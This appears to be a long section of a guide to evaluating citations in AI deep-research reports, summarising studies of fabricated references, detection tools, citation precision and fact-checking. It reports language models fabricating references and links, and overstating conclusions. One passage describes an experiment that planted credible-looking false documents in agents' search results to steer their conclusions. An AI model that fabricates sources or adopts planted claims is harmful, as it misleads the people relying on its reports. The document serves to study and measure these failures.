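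The wider search is necessary because databases have gaps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and matched 95.1% of them at the first attempt. They then used a language model to set aside non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They searched for the rest in Google Scholar.

Google Scholar also lists works that it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, and Zhao and colleagues report that a growing number of these entries don't match any real publication. One of the fabricated NeurIPS citations had already appeared in an early draft of another paper. A check should therefore locate the work itself, or a publisher's or library's record of it, rather than rely on another paper that cites it.

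The last step can't be skipped. In the computing-education audit, software flagged 464 candidates, and the researchers could confirm only 30 of them as hallucinated. An evaluator who had trusted the software would have reported about 15 times as many. The researchers were deliberately cautious, so a few of the other candidates may also have been fabricated.

For the example report, the procedure finds records for 19 of the 20 references. The remaining one fails every step, and a person confirms that it is fabricated. One of the 19 lists the wrong authors and needs correcting, but a reader can still use it to check the claim. The evaluator should report that 95% of the references exist and 90% are correct in every detail, and add that two of the 32 cited claims rely on the fabricated reference.

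### What detection tools miss and wrongly flag

Several free tools automate the first four steps. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references from three documents (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026). They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, ranging from unverifiable works to wrong authors and DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
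|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The false alarms matter more in a report with few bad references. At these rates, RefChecker would probably catch both problems in the example report, but it would also flag about nine of the 18 sound references. HalluCiteChecker would flag about five sound references and miss one of the two bad ones. Either way, a person would have to check a sizable part of the list. RefChecker is the better choice for deciding which references to check, since a person who looks only at flagged references can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a fabricated reference that the tool passed.

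The tools fail because they misread PDFs, depend on tidy formatting and search databases that leave out many real works. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of three databases that mostly cover computing and related sciences. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of one conference, which may explain some of its false alarms. The test was small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problem references, so the ranking could change with other documents.

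Fabricated references that mix real and invented details are the hardest to catch. Of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's corrected audit, nine combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of those nine included the real work's correct arXiv number. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

Shi, Sun and colleagues built a larger test, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They took 467 of the fakes from real manuscripts and made the other 2,500, mostly by altering real references, for example by swapping a key term in the title or adding a nonexistent coauthor. GPTZero's checker caught 72% of each group, which suggests that the artificial fakes are about as hard to detect as natural ones, at least for this checker.

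General-purpose language models can also check citations, with mixed results. In the same test, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the legitimate references, according to The Decoder. For *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), Ali and Elawady took 100 citations from student dissertations, replaced 10 with nonexistent works, and gave them to newer models in October 2026. Their prompt told the model to resolve each DOI or link, search five indexes for variations of the title, and return either a source with a link or "not found". Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 10 fabricated citations, and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. Ali and Elawady do not report how many legitimate citations the models flagged, so it is unclear whether they share GPT-5.2's weakness.

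### Models that cite from memory

Fabrication rates depend heavily on whether the model could search. The highest rates come from models that had to produce references from memory, and they are weak evidence of how often a deep-research agent fabricates them.

The best-known figures, now out of date, come from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, as Naser recounts.

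Naser's own audit covers ten models and 69,557 citations in four fields, including biomedicine and structural engineering. The share of fabricated citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%) but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Most of the ten were small, cheap models, so these are not rates for the best systems of the time.

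The rates are probably also too high, because they count every citation that scored below 80 as fabricated. When GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. It also found that eight of 75 citations with lower scores were real.

Newer models still invent references when they can't search. The biomedical study, from September 2026, tested 26 models without web access, and their fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every field. When a reference named a real paper, the typical error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. Readers who only glance at the reference miss this error, because they usually look at the first name.

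### Agents that search

An agent that searches the web retrieves real URLs but can still cite false ones. Rao and colleagues extracted the links from answers to the 100 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* and tested whether each page existed.

| System (2025) | Links per report | Dead, with no archived copy | Dead, but archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 3.5% | 6.6% |

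That comes to about 15 apparently invented links in an average Gemini report and one or two in an OpenAI report. Eight ordinary chat models with web search had rates between 3.0% and 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several retrieved pages, and that OpenAI's agent may be able to cite only pages it has visited. They could not inspect either system.

A dead link with an archived copy suggests that the system took the address from an out-of-date search index. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's chat models was missing from the archive, as one would expect if the models had made up the addresses. But each model supplied only 300 to 400 links, and the archive misses some real pages, so a few of these links may once have worked.

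Agents can fix most dead links themselves. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its links were still dead at the end. A link test is therefore a weak way to compare good agents once developers have built the same test into their products. It also can't show whether an agent replaced a dead link with a better source or with any page that opened.

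These agents date from 2025. There are few results on the strongest recent models, although ChatGPT Pro 5.5 invented no papers in the physics study's small rerun.

### Published papers whose authors used AI

Fabricated references are far less common in published papers, because authors write many references themselves and remove some of the fake ones. The rate in published papers therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent fabricates references.

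Zhao and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references had always failed to match a database record, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, and the failure rate was steady until late 2022. They took that rate as a baseline and treated any excess as hallucinated, without trying to identify individual fakes.

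By August 2025, the excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. The method detects only invented titles, so it misses blended references that keep a real title. But anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022 would raise the estimate. Fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the view that AI is the main cause.

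An audit in *The Lancet* found a much lower rate of fabricated references in biomedicine. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is one in 370. Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* figure includes earlier years, which had fewer fakes. The *Lancet* team also checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so its count excludes invented references that had neither. Both audits found that fabricated references are becoming more common. In the *Lancet* data, the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

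Two audits of computing conferences each found invalid or fabricated citations in 1% to 2% of papers. *GhostCite* found them in 604 of 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, with an 80.9% increase in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in nearly 300 of 17,842 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Careless copying may explain many of these citations, since 41.5% of researchers in *GhostCite*'s survey said they paste in bibliographic entries without checking them.

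### Consultancy and government reports

Business reports resemble the output of a deep-research agent more closely than journal articles do, and several have contained false references. In October 2025, the accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. In June 2026, GPTZero reported that only five of the report's 45 citations identified real sources accurately. Another 28 referred to a real source but reworded its title or gave false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

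Many of those 28 would have passed a simple existence check. The text was worse, with about half of its claims false or misattributed, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*. The bank UBS and Swiss Federal Railways told the *Financial Times* that the report's statements about them were wrong. KPMG withdrew the report. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the *Financial Times* verified the errors. Nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG's staff used or how much of the report it wrote, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

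GPTZero found that almost all the web addresses in an EY Canada report on loyalty schemes were broken or fake, and that more than half of the cited titles matched no real source. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, South Africa withdrew its national policy on AI because an AI system had made up six or more of the 67 academic works it cited. These cases came to light because someone went looking for errors, so they don't show how common the problem is.

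### How conferences and publishers respond

Some venues now punish fabricated references. The organisers of ACL 2026, a major language-processing conference, issued a statement on desk-rejecting (turning away without full review) papers with hallucinated references. Checks of the final versions had found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Researchers who use hallucinated references also face a ban from arXiv, according to a *Nature* news article that Badalova and Mayr cite.

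Other venues concentrate on screening. The AI conference ICLR hired GPTZero to check submissions, according to Fortune (2026). The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with suspicious references back to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*). The publisher PLOS doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

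Before these measures, screening missed most nonexistent citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, and that 85.3% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints survived into the journal version. Stricter penalties will deter some authors, but they also make false alarms more harmful. Because the checking tools flag between a quarter and three quarters of sound references, a person needs to confirm each fabrication before a venue rejects a paper or bans an author.

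### Real references that don't help

A reference can pass every step and still be worthless as evidence, for example because the work has been retracted. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) recommends looking up each DOI in the Retraction Watch database, which lists more than 60,000 retractions, because a language model will cite a retracted paper as readily as any other.

More often, the cited work is sound but irrelevant to the claim. An agent could attach a real study of teachers' opinions to every sentence about exam results and score 100% for existence. In the example report, eight cited claims lack support from their source. The existence check exposes the two that rest on the fabricated reference. The other six cite real works, so an evaluator can find them only by reading those works.

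## Checking that each source supports its claim

A model can now compare thousands of claims with the sources they cite. The score depends heavily on the evaluator's counting rules, so a figure such as "54% supported" means little to a reader who doesn't know them.

### From sentence to verdict

1. **Split.** Divide the report into claims, each with one checkable fact.
2. **Pair.** Match each claim with the citation or citations meant to support it.
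3. **Fetch.** Get the full text of each cited source, ideally the copy that the agent read.
4. **Find.** Locate the passages that bear on the claim.
5. **Judge.** Decide whether those passages support the claim fully, partly or not at all.

The standard behind the last step predates deep-research agents. In 2021, Google researchers proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, which a statement passes if a reader would agree that it is true "according to" the source. Two years later, the ALCE benchmark introduced claim-level citation precision and recall, as Chaganti notes.

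*Dr.Credit* (2026) includes a prompt for the judging step, with worked examples. In one, the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. Two sources that each confirm one of these facts together support the claim. A source that gives only the launch date supports half of it, and an article about the company's products is on topic but doesn't support it. The judge must not use outside knowledge or consider how authoritative the source is.

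When a claim has several citations, the *Dr.Credit* judge assesses each source alone and then all of them together. Many other evaluators test only one source at a time. A sentence that correctly combines two studies can then fail against each one, which penalises the agent for synthesis.

The right passage is hard to find in a long document, and a model judge may report support that isn't there. Hirsch and colleagues guard against this by having the judge copy every supporting passage word for word. Software then checks that each passage appears in the source material, and a second prompt tests whether the passages are enough to support the sentence.

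None of these steps tests whether the source is right, and 3 of the 24 supported claims in the example report are false or out of date.

### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. The example report has 32 citations, 24 of which support their claims, so its precision is 75%. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support whose citations support them. All 40 of the report's claims need support, and citations support 24 of them, so its recall is 60%.

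Some sentences in a report don't need a citation. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) doesn't require one for introductions, transitions, restatements of the question or summaries of claims already cited. A sentence that gives a number, a comparison or a research result does need a citation, and scores zero on recall without it.

Precision is easy to raise without improving the report. If the agent deleted its eight bad citations and kept the claims, precision would rise to 100%. Recall would stay at 60%, because a reader could still confirm only 24 of the 40 claims.

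Some evaluators prefer a single number. One tempting combination is the harmonic mean of the share of claims with a citation (80%) and the share of citations that hold up (75%):

2 × 0.80 × 0.75 ÷ (0.80 + 0.75) ≈ 0.77

The result, 77%, is higher than the report's precision and 17 points above the share of claims that a reader can confirm. Multiplying the same two shares gives 60%, which is the recall. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 67%. An evaluator who publishes a combined citation score therefore needs to say which two numbers went into it.

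### FACT and the count of effective citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al.) checks citations with a method called FACT. A model judge, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement and the URL it cites. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, the judge keeps only one. The tool Jina Reader then downloads the page's text, and the judge labels the statement either "support" or "not support", depending on whether the text contains enough evidence for it.

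FACT produces two scores. "Citation accuracy" is the average precision across tasks, counting a task as zero if the agent cites nothing. "Effective citations" is the average number of supported statement-source pairs per task. The example report has 24 effective citations if none are duplicates, and a citation accuracy of 75%. Its eight uncited claims affect neither score.

| System (April–May 2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
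|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |

The count of effective citations shows how much checkable material a report contains. A percentage doesn't, because an agent can reach 100% accuracy by making three safe statements. But the count also rises with length. Gemini's reports had nearly three times as many effective citations as OpenAI's and, by the same figures, more than twice as many unsupported ones (about 25 per task against 12). A reader who needs one sound answer about phone bans gains little from the extra facts and has more errors to find.

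Du and colleagues compared the judge with people on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Errors at those rates nearly cancel out, so the judge would score the example report at about 74% instead of 75%. It would still be wrong about one or two citations, which matters to someone who wants to correct the report.

FACT scores from different dates are hard to compare. When Du and colleagues published updated results in July 2025, Grok's accuracy had fallen from 84% to 73%, and Gemini's effective citations had risen from 111 to 165. They warned that Jina Reader fails on some links, or returns text that differs from what the AI companies' own tools retrieve, and that FACT results are for reference only. In May 2026, they replaced the judge with GPT-5.4-mini, so scores from before and after that change shouldn't be ranked together.

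### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

The largest recent comparison comes from a team at the accounting firm PwC. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and had each write cited reports. Software, not a model, then extracted the sentences and their links. Every pair of sentence and source went through three tests:

- **Link:** does the address return a readable page?
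- **Relevance:** is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
- **Support:** does the page contain the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence?

Onweller and colleagues call the last test "Fact Check" and its result "factual accuracy". The test compares a sentence only with the page it cites, so it measures citation precision and can't show whether the sentence is true.

| Model | Queries answered with valid citations | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported sentences |
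|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
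| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. The 11 commercial models cited relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the models' sentences. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would therefore usually be reassured, even when the page lacks the specific fact.

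Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more mix up the facts because they have to combine more passages. GPT-5 Mini cited the most passages (1,272) and had the lowest support of any commercial model.

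These figures are also far below most FACT scores, although the models are about a year newer. Stricter rules probably explain much of the difference, and several details of the method could lower the support score.

One is how much text the judge received. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a cut for the support test, but in their outline of the procedure, both tests receive the same page text. If the cut applied to both, the judge wouldn't have received a figure on page 10 of a government report. The opening would still show that the report was on topic, so a cut would produce this pattern of high relevance and low support.

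The support test gives zero if the page contradicts the sentence, doesn't contain the fact or leaves the judge uncertain. The score therefore doesn't distinguish false attributions from uncertain verdicts or cases where the downloading tool lost a table. Someone would have to reopen a sample of the failed pages to tell them apart. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge, but they don't report how often it was right.

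A report's precision also depends on how the software pairs sentences with citations. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often mean one citation to cover several sentences, but an agent may also add background that the citation isn't meant to cover. If each of the eight uncited claims in the example report came just before a cited claim whose source didn't support the uncited one, the software would count 40 pairs instead of 32, and precision would fall from 75% to 60%.

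The sample also seems to be smaller than the 130 queries named in the paper. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth. A rate of 83.3% is impossible with 130 queries, because 108 successes would give 83.1% and 109 would give 83.8%. Each model therefore probably answered 30 queries. If so, Pixtral Large's 51.4% comes from only five reports, and small gaps between the commercial models could be due to chance.

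The broad finding holds despite these objections. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, failed the support test on almost a quarter of its citations, and readers could infer almost nothing from a working link about whether the citation would pass. The exact percentages are less reliable. GPT-5 Mini's 39% is better read as a low score on a strict test than as proof that 61% of its citations were wrong.

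### Whether more searching weakens the citations

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches and page visits) two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported sentences | Claude Opus 4.6: supported sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
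| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% at every depth. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models suffer from information overload, and they report an average drop in support of about 42%, measured in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79% of its starting score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28%.

The two models declined in different ways, so an average of the two does not describe either one. More than half of GPT-5.4's loss came between 2 and 10 calls. Its score then fell slowly until 100 calls and halved at 150. Claude's score fell gradually and hardly changed after 50 calls.

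The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each row, but the percentages fit small samples. For Claude at 50 calls, 48 working links out of 49 citations would give the reported 98.0%, and 30 supported claims out of 49 would give the 61.2%. With a sample that size, chance could move the support score by about 14 points either way. The starting scores may rest on even fewer citations, since 80.0% could be 4 out of 5 and 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. Multiples of these numbers would also fit, but a report based on two tool calls probably has few citations. Chance is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's fall, but the size of Claude's decline is uncertain.

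The main test's results don't fit the depth test's well either. In the main test, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. If those are calls per query, GPT-5.4 should have scored below 40%, based on the depth test.

Overload is only one possible cause. An agent that searches longer may find longer documents and make more detailed claims about them. Detailed claims are harder to support, and long documents lose more text if the evaluator truncates them. A better test would give the judge whole documents and ask for the same number of claims at every search depth. Until someone runs that test, a long search is no evidence that the citations are sound, so an evaluator should check a thoroughly researched report as closely as a quick one.

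### Checking every listed source

A cited source may fail to support a claim even though another source in the same bibliography does. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, distinguishes this fault from a claim that no listed source supports. It uses two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources GPT-5 judged to support it.

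Comparing the grids gives several scores. "Citation accuracy" is again precision. "Citation thoroughness" is the share of all supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites. A statement is "unsupported" only if none of the listed sources supports it. In the paper's example, four of the seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. The answer cites four of the ten links in the support grid, so thoroughness is 40%. Only one of the six relevant statements is unsupported.

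Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine public systems 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 were on debated subjects, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels.

| Deep-research mode (August 2025) | Statements no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
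| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

Some of the high figures for unsupported statements don't fit the figures for citation accuracy. The average Perplexity answer had about 30 statements, seven of them relevant, and about six citations. With 58% of citations accurate, three or four per answer supported their statements. But with 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported, fewer than one per answer had support from any source. Both figures can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements, but the judge was told that a sentence with a citation is almost always relevant.

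For GPT-5 and two other configurations, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, so the column may contain a calculation error. The judge's verdicts on support also had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators over 100 checks. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its own table. The paper's safest finding is that citations were often wrong in every system, and its exact ranking deserves little weight.

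Comparing claims with sources can't show whether an answer is one-sided, because a one-sided answer can still have perfect citations. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested for this separately, calling an answer one-sided if it doesn't include at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. GPT-5's deep-research mode gave arguments for a ban on bottled water when they asked why it should be banned, and arguments against a ban when they asked why it should not.

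The measure is lenient, since a single contrary sentence is enough to pass. A minister who asks "Why should schools ban phones?" has asked for only one side, but the resulting report could omit every study that found no effect, even if each source it cites supports its claim. An evaluator can test for this by also asking why schools should not ban phones and comparing the sources the agent cites in each report.

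### Which agent introduced the error

A developer who wants to repair a bad citation needs to know where it went wrong. Hirsch and colleagues, who check each agent's output against its input, sort the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence relies on a note that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the note had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
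- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs and lost others.

To trace an error, evaluators start with an unsupported sentence in the final report and check whether the agent that wrote it was faithful to its notes. If it was, they check the agent that supplied the notes, and continue back until they find the error or reach the original page. They use the pages saved in the system's log, so paywalls and later edits can't affect the result.

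They traced errors in three open-source systems on 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. The orchestrator is the agent that assembles the final report.

| System (2026) | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

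AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the errors in the final reports, even though it made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agent. This is partly because many of the researcher's faulty notes never reach the report. The tracing method also raises the orchestrator's share, because it stops at the first agent that fails. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

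The right fix depends on the type of error. Most of MS-Agent's errors were faulty citations, and some of its reports cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of web pages. A programmer can fix that without changing the model. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, often attached invented statistics to real sources. Citations supported only 7% of the sentences that needed support in its reports, but the reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on RACE, *DeepResearch Bench*'s measure of report quality.

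Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher's notes with the original snippets raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. RACE scores barely changed. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the recall gains could be partly due to chance. The snippet repair is more convincing because it had the larger effect on precision and removes the step where the notes go wrong most often.

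### How the counting rules change the score

Evaluation methods differ in how they treat partial support. The precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a source that supports "some key points" of a statement. FACT allows only two verdicts, and its judge has to decide how much evidence is enough. The *DeepTRACE* judge can answer "full", "partial" or "none", but the grid records only yes or no, and the paper doesn't specify which one "partial" counts as.

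The size of each claim also affects the score. Suppose the example report says that a country banned phones in 2023 and that exam results then rose, but the source confirms only the ban. Under a strict test, the sentence fails if it is marked as one claim, but yields one success and one failure if it is split in two. Splitting sentences therefore usually gives more credit for partly supported ones than marking them whole under a strict test. It also makes it easier to compare agents that write sentences of different lengths.

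Evaluators must also decide how to score citations to pages their software can't read. About 15% of the pages in *DeepTRACE* were dead or behind a paywall, so Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left them out of any calculation that needs the full text. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link. Leaving pages out can favour an agent that cites sources nobody can check, while counting them as failures penalises agents for citing paywalled journal articles.

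The table applies these rules to the example report under two assumptions. The first is that four of the six misattributed claims each contain two facts, only one of which the source supports. The second is that four of the 24 supported claims cite articles that the expert could read but the software can't.

| Counting rule | Supported out of total | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's strict count | 24 of 32 | 75% |
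| Partial support counts fully | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Partial support counts half | 26 of 32 | 81% |
| Two-part claims split in two | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| Paywalled articles left out | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Paywalled articles counted as failures | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Citations also cover the uncited sentences before them | 24 of 40 | 60% |

The same report can score anywhere from 60% to 88%, depending on how the evaluator counts partial support and unreadable sources. That range is wider than the gap between most of the commercial models in *Cited but Not Verified*. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of citations with full, partial and no support, and list the unreadable sources separately, so that readers can apply their own scoring rule.

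The choice of judge also changes the score. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) calibrates the judge before relying on its scores. People first label a set of citations as supported or unsupported, and the judge scores each one. The evaluator then sets a cutoff low enough to avoid flagging supported citations but high enough to flag a chosen share of the unsupported ones, such as 90%. In new reports, a person reviews every citation that scores below the cutoff.

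With a 90% target, a person would see about seven of the example report's eight bad citations on average, along with some sound ones. A weak judge can still meet the target but sends more sound citations for review. The guarantee depends on the new citations resembling the labelled ones, so a cutoff set on biomedical papers may not work for ministry web pages.

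## Checking whether the claims are true and current

The expert who checked the 40 claims in the example report on phone bans found that 24 were supported and 30 were true, but only 21 were both.

| | True | False or out of date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited source supports the claim | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| The source doesn't support it, or there is no citation | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

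A reader who accepts only the supported claims will believe three false claims and miss nine true ones. The report's factual correctness is 75% (30 of 40 claims). Its citation precision is also 75%, but this is a coincidence.

### Why a supported claim can be false

The source itself may be wrong. In an experiment described in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, researchers wrote credible-looking documents arguing for a false conclusion and added them to agents' search results. A single document raised the average share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, and its position in the results hardly mattered. The documents usually imitated papers from respected institutions, so an ordinary bad web page may do less harm.

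A claim also has to be true for the period the question asks about. A source can be correct when published and wrong later, like the ministry page that still says there is no national ban. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research, found that agents sometimes made the opposite mistake, using the latest figures when the question had set an earlier cutoff.

Finally, a source may be too weak to support the claim. A report can accurately quote a study's conclusion that phone bans raise exam results and still mislead if the study covered only four schools. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines a related fault, called smoothing, in which a report draws a conclusion from several sources and states it more firmly or broadly than they support. To test a report's main conclusions, about seven per report, one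 agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searches for exceptions and counter-evidence. A judge then compares the findings topic by topic and scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

On questions about AI research, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, the level that Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. The figure was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, which scored 4 or 5, made up 2%, 4% and 35% of the systems' conclusions, respectively. An agent told to look for exceptions will find some for almost any firm statement, so the differences between systems are more informative than the rates themselves. The method also uses only the cited documents, so it can't catch a cautious claim that relies on a false source.

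### How an independent check works

Two earlier methods set the pattern. FActScore, from 2023, splits a text into short facts and reports the share that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, sends a series of Google queries about each fact and judges it from the snippets that come back. A check of a research report has four steps:

1. **Rewrite.** Make the claim stand alone. A search engine can do nothing with "It now covers them too", so the checker needs "The national ban on phones in schools covers primary schools", along with the date that matters.
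2. **Search.** Look for evidence without using the report's own sources. Ten news stories based on one press release count as one source.
3. **Weigh.** Where sources conflict, compare their authority, their dates and what exactly each one measured.
4. **Decide.** Label the claim supported, contradicted or undecided, and record the evidence and the reasoning. "Supported" here refers to the evidence that the checker found, whatever the report cites.

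The judge that Wu and colleagues use gives each claim separate verdicts for its citation and its truth. It can consult sources beyond those in the report to decide whether a claim is true, but those extra sources can't make a bad citation pass. The judge must not treat a failed download as a contradiction, or assume that two results conflict when they come from different conditions.

Huang and colleagues used an automated checker to recheck an older set of scientific claims. One claim, which was labelled true in the set, was that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Newer studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, and the checker marked the claim false. But those studies covered a broader range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so they don't directly contradict the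 claim, and "undecided" seems the safer verdict.

Claims can also be too broad to confirm or refute. One report called reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects in changing conditions. The expert found reviews that called it promising but little systematic comparison with the alternatives, so they marked the claim inconclusive.

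### Claims with no citation

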